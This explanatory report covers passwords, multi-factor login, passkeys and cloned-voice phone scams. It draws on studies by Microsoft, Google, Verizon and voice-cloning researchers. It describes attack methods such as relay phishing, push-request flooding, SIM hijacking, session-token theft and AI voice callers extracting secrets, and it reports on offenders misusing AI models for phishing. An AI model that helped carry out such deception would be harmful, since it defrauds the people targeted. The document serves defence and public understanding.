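According to studies cited by Li and Wang, the average person has 80 to 107 online accounts. Nobody can memorise that many random passwords, so the practical answer is a password manager, which generates a random password for each account, keeps them all in an encrypted store and fills them in at login. The owner has to remember only the master password that opens the store. It should withstand offline guessing, in case a thief copies the store, and six randomly chosen words are easier to remember than 12 random characters.

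A password manager helps mainly when its owner replaces old passwords with generated ones. NIST says managers make people more likely to choose strong passwords, especially if they include a generator, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which managers had little effect on password reuse. Langlois's data suggest how both could be true. In the saved logins that malware had collected from 14,742 devices, only 49% of the typical user's passwords were distinct. These people had software that remembered their passwords, but they still reused them, though people whose computers catch malware may also be more careless than most. The email account is the best place to start replacing passwords, because an intruder there can reset the rest.

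People can also use Have I Been Pwned's *Pwned Passwords* to check whether a password has already leaked, without revealing it. The user's browser hashes the password and sends only the first five characters of the hash. The service returns the rest of every leaked hash that starts with those characters, and the browser looks for a match. There are about a million possible five-character beginnings, so the characters sent reveal very little about the password. Websites use the same list to reject leaked passwords when customers choose them, and the service now handles more than 18 billion requests a month.

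The police also add to the list. Hunt (2025), in *Processing 630 Million More Pwned Passwords, Courtesy of the FBI*, reports that the FBI sent him 630 million passwords from a suspect's devices, 46 million of which were new to him. But the list always lags behind the criminals, so a password missing from it may still be a bad one. The man with the two exclamation marks and the subscriber with the complex eight-character password would both have passed the check until Hunt added the new collection, although criminals already had their passwords.

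Current NIST guidance reflects much of this evidence. A password that is the only proof of identity must have at least 15 characters, and one used with a second login step at least eight. Services should accept passwords up to at least 64 characters long. They must allow password managers and check each new password against a list of common and leaked ones. That list can be fairly short because it only has to cover what an attacker might try before reaching the limit on attempts.

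NIST also forbids two rules that many people know from work. Services may not demand a mixture of capitals, digits and symbols, and they may not make people change their passwords at regular intervals, though they must force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. People respond to demands for a mixture in predictable ways. Someone who wanted "password" is likely to pick "Password1", and then "Password1!" if the site insists on a symbol. Leaked passwords are now the more common problem in workplaces. Descope, which sells login software, summarised figures from Verizon's 2026 report in which 4% of users had a password that had already leaked, while under 1% of passwords failed basic complexity rules. (The rules themselves probably explain much of that second figure, since many employers enforce them.)

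No service can fully enforce the most important rule, which is to use a different password for every account, so avoiding reuse is up to the customer. A website can reject "Shark0301" if it is on a list of leaked passwords, but it cannot check whether a new customer uses "shark03" somewhere else.

### What a perfect password cannot stop

A long, random password doesn't help if an attacker steals it. Malware on a computer can record what the owner types or copy the passwords saved there. NIST notes that recording keystrokes, phishing and other ways of tricking people work as well on long, complex passwords as on simple ones. A password manager may make an infection worse, because a thief who gets into it has every password stored there. The owner then has to change them all from a clean device, starting with email and the bank.

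A fake login page also receives whatever the victim types. Password managers help a little, because most offer a password only at the web address where the owner saved it. If the manager offers nothing on what looks like the bank's page, the page may be fake, but a hurried customer can still copy and paste the password. Some fake pages immediately pass the login to the real site and keep the resulting session, which can also defeat some kinds of second login step.

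Customers also depend on how well a service protects its data. If a shop stores passwords without hashing them, a thief who copies the file can read even a random 12-character password. Using a different password for every service limits the damage to that shop. But thieves can often reach customers' data without their passwords. Insurance Journal (2026), summarising Verizon's latest report, attributes 13% of the break-ins Verizon analysed at organisations to stolen passwords and 31% to software flaws. A year earlier, Verizon's figure for stolen passwords was 22%.

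## How much does a second login step add, and where does it fail?

A thief can do little with a stolen password if the service also requires something only the owner has. In the shoe-shop case, the program with the leaked password would have reached a page requiring a code from the woman's phone, and it would probably have moved on to the next name on its list. A thief who persists has to get the second proof as well, and how hard that is depends on the type of multi-factor authentication (MFA) the account uses.

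### What each method proves

The most familiar method is a one-time code, which the service texts to the phone number it has on file and the user types into the login page. The owner may tell someone else the code, so a correct code doesn't prove that the person logging in owns the phone. An attacker has to get the code from the owner or take over the phone number.

An authenticator app generates one-time codes on the phone itself. At set-up, the app and the service store the same secret, and each then calculates the current code from that secret and the time of day. The phone company isn't involved, so a thief can't get the codes by taking over the phone number. He has to copy the secret, or get a current code from the owner and use it within about a minute. Text-message codes can stay valid for hours or even days, according to Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login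 Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, a study of Google accounts.

With push approval, the service sends a request to the account owner's registered phone, and the owner taps a button to allow the login. The tap proves that somebody holding the phone approved the login, but not that the owner started it. An attacker who has the password can start a login on his own computer and get in if the owner taps the button once. Some services display a number on the login page that the user must enter on the phone. An owner who didn't start the login doesn't have this number unless the attacker supplies it.

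A passkey is a secret key that the user's devices store for one site. A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a computer, that does the same job. At login the site sends a random number, and the device uses the secret key to compute a reply that nobody without the key could produce. The reply also proves that the browser is on the site the key belongs to. To use the key, an attacker would have to get hold of the device and unlock it, or copy the key from wherever the owner keeps it. Many sites accept a passkey in place of a password, and this still counts as MFA because a thief needs both the device and the fingerprint, face or PIN that unlocks it.

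### The study behind "99%"

The best-known measurement of MFA comes from Microsoft. In *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how many accounts issued by employers, universities and other organisations were broken into between April and September 2022. Nobody has that number, because many victims change their password without telling anyone, and Microsoft can't inspect billions of accounts by hand.

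The researchers therefore borrowed the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to estimate things that people under-report, such as drug use. It combines an exact count of some of the cases with an estimate of the share of all cases that the count covers.

1. Specialists examined the logs of accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They confirmed 1,525 break-ins to accounts with MFA and 15,195 to accounts without it.
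2. A random sample of all accounts suggested that the specialists had seen about 2.6% of the break-ins to accounts with MFA and 0.21% of those to accounts without it.
3. Dividing each count by its share gave about 59,000 break-ins with MFA and 7.1 million without.
4. Dividing those totals by the number of accounts gave a risk of 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without.

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%, calculated the same way as vaccine effectiveness. Meyer and colleagues also reported that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure, but that figure alone overstates the benefit, since nearly 99% of accounts without MFA stayed secure too.

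Sampling error matters little, because the reduction would still be about 98.9% at the least favourable end of both ranges the researchers gave for the shares in step 2. It is less clear how much of the difference MFA caused. Employers decided which accounts had it, and an employer who insists on MFA may be careful in other ways, which would make MFA look more effective than it is. Employers may also have protected the accounts that attackers most wanted, which would make it look less effective. Because the specialists looked at accounts with suspicious activity, they may have missed intruders who behaved like the owner.

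A second test in the same paper is closer to the situation of the woman with the leaked password. The researchers examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, looking at the 30 days before anyone discovered the leak. They could confirm that attackers had tried the password on 7,861 accounts with MFA. MFA blocked the attackers on 98.56% of these, so they got into about 113. This figure measures how often the second step held once the attacker had the password, and doesn't compare accounts with and without MFA.

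Text-message codes failed in 1.66% of these cases, app codes in 0.99% and app notifications in 0.97%, so the app failed about 40% less often than text messages. There were too few break-ins for the small gap between app codes and app notifications to be meaningful. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which makes the app, but phone notifications also did better than text messages in Google's data.

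### Which attackers the 99% describes

Microsoft gives individuals a simpler version of the figure in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), saying that MFA "can block over 99% of identity-based attacks". That percentage reflects the current mix of attacks, most of which are crude.

In alerts that Microsoft (2025) collected between April and June of that year, over 97% of attacks on login identities were password spraying or brute force. The rest were mostly thefts of session tokens by malware, at 2.4%. Relay phishing, in which a fake site passes the victim's login to the real one and keeps the resulting session, made up 0.24%, and direct attacks on MFA 0.0033%. A program that tries common passwords on a million accounts cannot answer a request for a code, so MFA stops nearly all of the 97% and leaves its users exposed mainly to the other 3%.

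Doerfler and colleagues, from Google and New York University, studied logins from February to May 2018 that Google's systems had flagged as suspicious, and grouped the attackers by how hard they tried. Google responds to such a login with a challenge, an extra check that may appear even if the account owner never turned on MFA. The researchers compared 300,000 challenges given to bots, 50,867 given to people using phished passwords, and 453 given to attackers targeting particular victims. The table shows the share of challenges that the attackers failed.

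| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| App code | 100% | 94% | too few cases |
| Approval on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | two attempts, both failed |
| Code sent to a second email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Stating the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Stating the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | too few cases |

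The 99% figure depends on who is attacking. Suppose 1,000 attackers hold the passwords of people who use text-message codes. If 970 are bots and 30 are phishers, Google's rates imply that about one gets in, so the codes stop 99.9%. If 700 are bots, 200 are phishers and 100 are targeted attackers, 32 get in and the codes stop 96.8%. The codes are equally good against each type of attacker in both cases, and a targeted attacker gets past them about a quarter of the time.

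Some of the entries are weak evidence. The security key's perfect score against phishers has a margin of error of 28 percentage points, so it rests on only about ten cases. The targeted attacks involved just 214 accounts. The researchers warned that some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked, without attempting the challenge, so the bots' total failure may understate what they could do. All the data are from 2018, years before AI agents could operate a web browser.

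Microsoft's 97% is a share of attempts, while Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), a yearly report on data breaches at organisations, covers break-ins that succeeded between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these, 13% began with abused credentials, 16% with phishing, and another 6% with a live exchange, often by phone, in which the attacker deceived somebody. The two companies studied different organisations, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but password guessing clearly makes up a far larger share of attempts than of successes.

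Part of the drop from 22% the previous year to 13% comes from a new category for live deception. Without that category, the figure would have been 16%. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of the break-ins, more than any other method Verizon tracked. In one spraying attack on 12.2 million accounts, Microsoft found that only 1.5% of login attempts had the right password and then faced an MFA check. Microsoft attributes that low share to how few of the accounts used MFA.

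### How attackers get past codes and prompts

The simplest way to steal a login code is to ask for it, for example by phoning a customer and claiming to be from their bank's fraud department. The caller first starts a login in the customer's name, so the code the customer reads out is genuine. This works with both text-message and app codes, and a caller can also persuade someone to tap "yes" on a prompt. A good rule is never to read out a code to someone who rang you. Refusing to read one out on any call would be too strict, because some companies ask for a code when a customer rings them.

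A thief can also take over the phone number by posing as the customer and persuading the phone company to move it to his own SIM card. Often the first sign of the theft is that the victim's phone loses its signal. App codes, prompts and passkeys don't depend on the number, which is one reason some regulators want banks to stop using text messages for logins.

Push approval can fail when an attacker who has the password sends request after request, perhaps in the middle of the night, until the owner taps "yes" by mistake or to make it stop. Requiring the owner to type in a number shown on the login page prevents most accidental approvals. An unexpected request usually means that somebody already has the password, so the owner should refuse it and change the password.

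Relay phishing defeats all of these methods except passkeys and security keys. The victim follows a link to a copy of a login page and enters a username and password, which the copy immediately sends to the real site. The real site asks for the second step, the victim completes it, and the site issues its session token to the attacker. The victim makes no obvious mistake after clicking the link, because the code or prompt arrives when it should. Criminals can rent this as a ready-made service, although police have shut some of these services down.

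In Google's data, phishers passed 4% of text-message challenges but only 1% of prompts. Doerfler and colleagues think the main reason is that a prompt shows the device type and location of the person trying to log in, so the account's owner may notice a login from another continent. They suggest that hijacked phone numbers and text-message codes staying valid for longer could also explain part of the gap. The advantage of prompts may have shrunk, because Microsoft now lists imitating the user's location among criminals' tactics.

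### Stealing the session instead

A second login step can't stop a thief who has a session token, because he doesn't need to log in. He can get a token through relay phishing or through malware that copies tokens and saved passwords from the victim's browser. In Microsoft's 2025 alerts, this malware was ten times as common as relay phishing.

This malware reaches many home computers. Microsoft found one family of it on more than 267,000 Windows devices in the 20 worst-affected countries in two months of 2025, including 15,647 in the United States. It usually arrives with pirated software, through malicious adverts, or from a web page that tells visitors to paste a command into their computer. Avoiding all three prevents more session theft than choosing a better kind of login code.

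After a token is stolen, the owner can log out of every device on many services, which makes the stolen token useless. Changing the password has the same effect on only some services. The owner should first remove the malware or use a different device, or the thief will collect the new token. In a related attack, criminals trick people into giving a malicious app permission to read their account. According to Microsoft, that access bypasses MFA and continues after a password change, so it's worth checking the list of connected apps as well.

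Services control the remaining protections. They can make tokens expire sooner, tie them to one device or ask users to prove their identity again before a large payment.

### Account recovery

People lose phones and forget passwords, so every service needs a way to let them back in. An attacker can use that recovery process too, and if the service resets the second step for him, he doesn't have to break it.

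Google's results show that some recovery checks are weak. Asking for the account's phone number stopped only 26% of phishers, probably because fake login pages often ask for it too. Bots knew the owner's registered second email address 27% of the time, most likely from leaked data. Security questions stopped 93% of phishers, but largely because victims couldn't remember their own answers well enough to give them away. Among those who attempted an answer, 22% of phishers and only 38% of genuine owners trying to recover an account got it right.

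Strict checks lock out some genuine owners, so services hesitate to impose them. In one experiment, Google interrupted random users on their usual devices with a challenge they could skip after five seconds. Only 45% entered the text-message code and 35% answered the prompt. Even people who had turned on two-factor login passed only 82% of text-message challenges and 67% of security-key challenges. Almost everyone who tried to use a security key succeeded, and nearly all the failures came from people who gave up or chose another method. Over 97% of all users got into their accounts within a short time.

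Google offered each person the strongest check their account allowed. An account with a phone attached got only phone-based or similar checks at login, and somebody who failed one couldn't choose an easier type. Google sometimes accepted weak proofs for account recovery, such as the account's creation date, but only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor login. Turning it on therefore also protects account recovery, at least on services that follow the same policy.

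An account that can be recovered by email is only as safe as the mailbox. Phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a second email address, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some of the phishers had already broken into that address. The intruder in the shoe-shop customer's mailbox could have read any codes that her other accounts sent there.

Some services also let staff reset an account. Verizon describes attackers who phone a company's help desk, pose as a user who needs a new password, and succeed often enough to be worth tracking. Its figures cover workplaces, but phone companies and banks also have staff who help customers regain access.

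Owners can close some of these routes themselves. They can register a second device or security key, and print the backup codes that many services provide and keep them at home. They can also answer security questions with random text saved in a password manager.

### Which of these failures AI makes cheaper

AI saves attackers the most work where they have to talk or write to the victim. Getting one code used to take a person several minutes on the phone, but an AI voice can now make such calls in bulk. Software already did the technical part of relay phishing, but somebody still had to write a message that made people click. In Heiding's experiment, messages from an automated program worked as well as those from human experts. Recovery questions are also easier to answer when an AI agent can collect a person's old addresses and schools with little effort.

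AI makes less difference to the other failures. A simple program can send repeated push requests, and malware copies session tokens without AI. AI can then help attackers search the stolen data for valuable accounts and get into them before the tokens expire. It helps somewhat more with hijacking a phone number, because an AI voice can talk to the phone company, but the thief still has to get past the company's checks.

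The greatest uncertainty concerns targeted attacks. In Google's study, text-message challenges stopped 76% of them, and Doerfler and colleagues attribute the attackers' successes to better tools and more time spent on each victim. AI could let criminals put that much effort into attacking ordinary people, and text-message codes might then protect them less well than they do now. The 76% figure shouldn't be treated as a forecast, though, because it comes from skilled attackers in 2018 who had chosen their victims for a reason.

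There is some evidence that AI had not yet had this effect by late 2025. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 offenders who had misused its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44% of the methods of getting into victims' systems for which they sought AI's help. Yet phishing's share of break-ins at organisations has barely changed in several years. Verizon concluded that AI may not have made phishing more successful against these organisations, but added that it can't measure fraud against individuals, which may have become more successful. Its incident data also end before the surge in attacks in autumn 2026.

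### Why a passkey gives a fake site nothing

One-time codes fail against a fake site because a code works wherever somebody types it. Doerfler and colleagues point out that an app that generates codes can't detect which site the user is visiting. A passkey removes this weakness by making the web address part of the proof. If criminals send a bank customer a link to a convincing copy of the bank's login page, the customer's passkey won't work there because the address is different.

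1. When she created the passkey, her phone generated two linked keys. The private key stays on her devices. The bank received the public key, which can check a reply made with the private key but can't make one. Her phone stored the passkey under the bank's web address.
2. She opens the fake page, which has a slightly different address. Behind it, the criminals start a login at the real bank, and the bank sends them a fresh random number.
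3. The fake page passes that number to her browser and asks for a passkey.
4. Her browser looks for a passkey stored under the address of the page she is actually on. It finds none, so there is nothing for her to approve.
5. Even if she had earlier created a passkey on the fake site by mistake, it wouldn't help the criminals. Her device would reply with the wrong key and include the fake address in its reply. The bank would reject it on both counts.

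A phishing-resistant login doesn't depend on the user spotting a wrong address, because the browser checks it exactly. A caller can't trick the user into reading out a code, because the user never sees one. Thieves who copy a bank's records get only public keys, which don't let them log in anywhere. They also can't guess the private key online or try it at other services, because it is long, random and different for every site.

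The main evidence for passkeys is their design. Google's security-key data is consistent with it, but about ten failed phishing attempts and two failed targeted attacks are too few to be convincing on their own.

### What passkeys leave open

Many sites that accept passkeys also keep the password. A fake page can claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password and a text-message code instead, and relay phishing then succeeds as before. Attackers do look for easier routes, and in Google's data, phishers who faced a text-message challenge switched to a different one in 38% of cases. The owner gets the full benefit only by removing the password and text-message codes from the account, where the service allows that. Even if they remain, the passkey helps, because a password request on a site where the owner normally uses a passkey is a reason to stop.

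Account recovery is also a weak point, because a help desk that resets accounts for a convincing caller will reset one with a passkey. Most passkeys sync between a person's devices through an account with Apple, Google or a password manager, so losing a phone doesn't mean losing every login. That account needs the strongest protection, since an intruder who gets into it may be able to reach the passkeys. A physical security key avoids this risk because the secret never leaves it, but its owner needs a spare in case it gets lost.

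Malware on the device can wait until the owner has logged in with a passkey and then copy the session token, as it could after any other login. Someone who has the phone and knows its PIN can usually use its passkeys. Most people are unlikely to face this, but it matters to anyone whose partner or relative might misuse their accounts.

A passkey would not have protected the grandfather either, since he made the payment himself. A scammer can also persuade the victim to install a program that gives the scammer control of the computer. Verizon describes a workplace version, in which attackers flood an employee's inbox with junk and then offer help while posing as the IT department. Once the victim has logged in, the scammer can use the victim's session on the victim's own device.

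The table shows how each method fares against each failure. "Holds" means the method itself prevents the attack, assuming the site accepts no weaker method in its place.

| Failure | Text-message code | App code | Push approval | Passkey or security key | Does AI make the attack cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen or guessed password | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Somewhat, through better guesses |
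| A caller asks for the code or a tap | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds | Yes, by making the calls |
| A hijacked phone number | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | A little |
| Repeated requests | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails, unless the user must enter a number | Does not apply | Hardly |
| Relay phishing | Fails | Fails | Fails, though less often in Google's data | Holds | Yes, by writing the messages |
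| A stolen session token | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Hardly for the theft, more for using the loot |
| Weak account recovery | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes, through research and calls |
| The owner logs in and pays a scammer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Yes, through cloned voices and chat |

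## Can people recognise a cloned voice on the phone?

People usually cannot recognise a cloned voice on the phone. In a large test described below, listeners typically mistook a clone for the real speaker about four times in five. This leaves people like the grandfather more exposed to fraud, because his first chance to avoid it was to notice that the voice was not his granddaughter's.

### How software copies a voice

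Cloning software first learns from recordings of many people how to turn text into speech. It then needs only a sample of one person's voice to copy it. As Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) explain in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, one part of the software reduces the sample to a set of numbers that describe how the person sounds. A second part uses those numbers to work out how she would say any text, including words she has never spoken, and a third turns the result into sound. A related method, voice conversion, starts from another person's speech and changes the voice while keeping the words.

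Older systems needed a large collection of recordings for every new voice. According to Sun and colleagues, recent ones need only a few seconds, while *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), another survey, gives a figure of under 30 seconds. A holiday video or a voicemail greeting can be long enough, so few families could keep every usable sample away from attackers. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, mention a commercial service that starts at $5 a month. They also describe the fake phone message of January 2024 in which President Biden seemed to tell New Hampshire voters to skip the primary election. The man who made the audio earned $150 for it.

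Cloned voices still have flaws. Sun and colleagues point out that the software tends to drift towards an average speaker, so a copy can sound human without reproducing the person's own habits of speech. The software may also handle accents unevenly and cope badly with a noisy voice sample. A close relative is probably most likely to notice these flaws, but they are harder to hear on the phone. A traditional phone line carries only sounds between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes much of the detail in breaths and in consonants such as "s" and "f". Mobile networks also compress speech, although newer connections carry a wider range of frequencies. A listener can easily blame an odd sound on the line or on the caller's crying.

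### What the listening tests found

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners did not know that some of the voices were artificial.

The median listener said "same person" every time when both clips were real recordings of one person, and 83% of the time when one clip was real and the other a clone. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners were not saying "same" to everything. The comparison with a family call is imperfect because these listeners had just heard the real voice, whereas the grandfather had to rely on memory. But he had known his granddaughter's voice for years, while they were judging strangers.

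Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or made by AI. They recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices; guessing would have scored 50%. That is too inaccurate to be useful at home. Suppose one in every hundred calls from a person's family were a clone, which is surely far more than the real share. Someone as accurate as these listeners who hung up on every voice that sounded artificial would cut off about 32 of the 99 genuine callers, and would still have a 39% chance of believing the clone.

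Better clones are even harder to spot. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Fifty British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well people can tell two things apart, allowing for any general tendency to favour one answer. A score of zero means they cannot tell them apart. The score was 0.10 for clones, against 1.30 in a separate experiment with generic AI voices, which do not imitate anybody. The average rates in the Barrington study give a d′ of roughly 0.7. The longer voice samples may explain some of the gap between the two studies, but Lavan and colleagues also removed some possible clues by cutting breaths from all their recordings,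 real and cloned, and replacing faulty clips.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) also tested generic voices but, unusually, used scripts based on real types of scam. Twenty-two people heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds about bank fraud, tax trouble and prizes, half read by people and half by AI. They got 37.5% right on average, and d′, which measures how well they could tell the two apart, was close to zero. Bhatti and colleagues describe this as worse than guessing, but that is misleading because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Somebody who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 37.5% on average. The study is weak evidence about family calls because it had few listeners, only two human speakers and no cloned voices. The reasons people gave are more useful. Many took pauses and "um"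 as signs of a human, although the researchers had written both into the scripts for the AI voices.

The largest of these tests, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, suggests that people are growing suspicious of real voices too. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, covering 138 systems for making or altering speech. Compared with a 2021 test, accuracy on fake clips had barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real ones had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. The study concludes that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes but have come to distrust real speech. The figures could also mean that the fakes improved and people kept catching them only by calling more of everything fake.

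In the table, a listener who could hear no difference at all would have two percentages that add up to 100.

| Study | Artificial voices | Artificial voices recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones from two short recordings | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones from about four minutes of speech | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic AI voices | 59% | 81% |
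| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | Output of 138 systems | 71% | 64% |

People do little better at spotting other kinds of fake. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), titled *As good as chance* in an earlier version, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants, covering several kinds of AI-made media.

### What happens when the phone rings

In all these tests, people knew they had to judge a voice, whereas the grandfather was busy with an emergency. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool when their attention is elsewhere. The few experiments with calls suggest that listeners often don't judge the voice at all.

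The closest match to the grandfather's case is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One person in each pair let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a scam call in that voice that appeared to come from that person's number. Together, the voice and number were highly persuasive. The participants thought the scam would work especially well in family emergencies, and the only immediate defence they saw was a code word agreed in advance. Fourteen people are too few to show what share of the public would be fooled, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the voice and the number.

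*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger but less realistic study. In it, 4,100 American adults listened to recordings of scam calls or read transcripts, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would or might. For calls from a relative in distress, the figure was 36%. The 36% may be too high, because it includes people who were merely unsure, or too low, because nobody was frightened for a real relative. The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that scam calls made by people on American wages would lose money, while several of the AI voice systems could make a profit, much as in the invented $300 scam.

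Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested an AI caller in live conversation in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* ("vishing" is phishing by voice). Their system, ViKing, rang 240 volunteers and talked to them without human help, using stock voices rather than clones. The volunteers played a secretary at an invented company, with a sheet of invented information, some of it confidential. Each took three calls, and in one of them ViKing tried to extract a manager's phone number, a password or a social security number. It got the information it was after from 124 volunteers (52%).

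Warnings greatly reduced the share of people who gave the information away. Among 60 people whom the researchers told only to be professional, 77% gave it away. Among the 60 who received the strongest warning, including the information that criminals had already targeted the company by phone, 33% did. The warnings covered what a secretary should keep secret, not how an artificial voice sounds. Of the 116 people who gave nothing useful away, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email to the company's general address, which they could do without knowing whether they were talking to a machine.

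The volunteers had nothing of their own to lose, and Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying their percentages directly to real life. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16 at early 2024 prices.

In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) describe a test on people who did not know they were being tested. In March 2017 they rang 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University with ten versions of a recorded message, 300 phones for each. The message told people to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their social security number. For ethical reasons the researchers recorded only that somebody had pressed a key. They left out people who later said they had not believed the call.

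The story made the clearest difference. When the message supposedly came from the university's payroll office, 39 of 600 people apparently fell for it, against 3 of 600 when it supposedly came from the tax authority. Several of those who were not taken in said they knew the tax authority would never call like that. The test could not show that a human voice worked better than an obviously older kind of synthetic voice (6 victims in 300 against 2). Most calls reached an answering machine, so the success rate among people who listened was higher than these figures.

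### The number on the screen

Caller ID works much like the return address on an envelope. The caller's side supplies the number, and phone networks were built to pass it on without checking it. Internet calling has made it cheap to fake a number. If the fake number matches an entry in the victim's contacts, the victim's own phone adds the name and perhaps the photograph. The grandfather would see his granddaughter's face on the screen before he heard the cloned voice.

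There is limited good evidence on how much a fake number adds to a scam. The results of the Arizona experiment do not support its summary's claim that spoofed caller ID was the key factor. The payroll message tricked 31 of 300 people when the phone displayed a plausible office name and 21 of 300 when it did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also had the university's telephone service add a new name to its directory rather than faking a known number. They did find a difference for the tax message, which tricked 12 people when it came from a toll-free number and 2 when it came from a Washington number. None of the calls came from a university number, but three people thought the payroll or bonus call had, apparently because of its local area code.

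Whatever the size of the effect, a familiar voice and a familiar number should no longer count as proof of who is calling, even together, because one criminal can fake both in the same call. Networks can now verify some numbers, but even a genuine number shows only which line the call came from, and the speaker may have stolen the phone or taken over the number.

### Does practice or careful listening help?

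Training helps people recognise cloned voices a little, at best. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment in which hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved accuracy only slightly, and another in which a short course on cues such as pitch, pauses and breathing helped students with clips they had been unsure about. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that after brief training, people's brains responded differently to real and artificial voices, but they got no better at telling them apart. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, reports mixed results from attempts to improve people's judgment.

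General security courses may not help. Of the 22 people in the scam-clip experiment, nine had taken part in a security awareness programme. Those nine misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately than shorter ones, and spontaneous speech more accurately than sentences read aloud. In a follow-up with 30 people, the median accuracy was 57% for read sentences and 77% for spontaneous answers, though the researchers could not separate the effect of spontaneity from that of length. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, and advise ignoring background noise, which many listeners relied on but which did not help. The most accurate listeners paid more attention to the pace of speech and to accent.

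The advice to keep the caller talking may fail against a criminal who speaks through voice conversion software, because he would supply natural hesitations of his own. The clones in this experiment only read out transcripts of what real people had said, and did not have to hold a conversation. ViKing was slightly less successful on longer calls, but this may be because reluctant people took longer to say no. Staying on the line also gives the caller more time to put pressure on a frightened listener. An open question is more useful if only the real person would know the answer, because the listener can then judge the answer instead of the voice. A voice that sounds wrong is still a good reason to hang up and ring the relative, but a convincing voice is not enough reason to pay.

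### Can software do better?

Software can examine features of a recording that people do not notice, and Barrington and colleagues say it outperforms human listeners on some of them. But it usually works on finished recordings, and the grandfather needed an answer during the call. To check calls as they happen, a phone, a network or some other company has to analyse private conversations.

Accuracy is also uneven. Sun and colleagues say that methods for detecting artificial voices lag behind those for fake images and video. They cite one study in which people and software tended to fail on the same kinds of fake. In another, people recognised real voices more reliably than several detectors did, and caught some robotic-sounding clips that the detectors missed. Phone audio is likely to make detection harder, because many detectors look for small irregularities in the sound that a narrow, compressed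 phone signal can remove or blur. A detector's score on clean recordings therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would do on the grandfather's call.

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because nearly all calls use real voices. Suppose a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real voices, and that one call in 10,000 uses a clone. Among a million calls, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one warning in a hundred would be right. People would soon ignore it. Those who did trust it might relax when it gave no warning, although it would have missed ten clones. It also wouldn't be meant to flag scammers who used their own voices.

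Artificial voices are not always a sign of fraud, either. Businesses use them for customer service, and Lavan and colleagues note that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a clone of their former voice. Even a perfect detector of artificial voices would flag these legitimate uses.

Makers of voice software could help by putting a watermark in everything it produces, a signal that people cannot hear but a phone could recognise. This would avoid much of the guesswork, but Barrington and colleagues point out that criminals would switch to services that leave the watermark out. Criminals could also use open-weight models, whose makers cannot stop anyone from removing the watermarking feature. The absence of a watermark would therefore not show that a voice was real.

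## Does a family passphrase or a call back stop the scam?

A family passphrase can stop a scam that uses a cloned voice, and so can hanging up and ringing the relative on a number already saved in the phone. Either check works only if a frightened person uses it. Nobody appears to have published a trial measuring whether families who use these checks lose less money, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how they work.

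### What a passphrase proves

Suppose the grandfather and his granddaughter had already agreed on the word "rhubarb". When the crying caller begs for bail money, he asks for the word. If the caller gives it, he can infer that she is his granddaughter, because nobody else should know it. He still doesn't know whether her story is true or whether she is speaking freely, and she hasn't confirmed who he is.

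The word is a kind of credential, and the grandfather does the job of the login page. A login page asks for the password every time, though, and never feels sorry for anyone. For the word to stop the call, five things must hold:

1. The family agreed on it before the call.
2. Nobody outside the family has learned it.
3. Both people remember it while one or both are frightened.
4. The person who answers the phone asks for it.
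5. That person refuses to pay without it, whatever excuse the caller makes.

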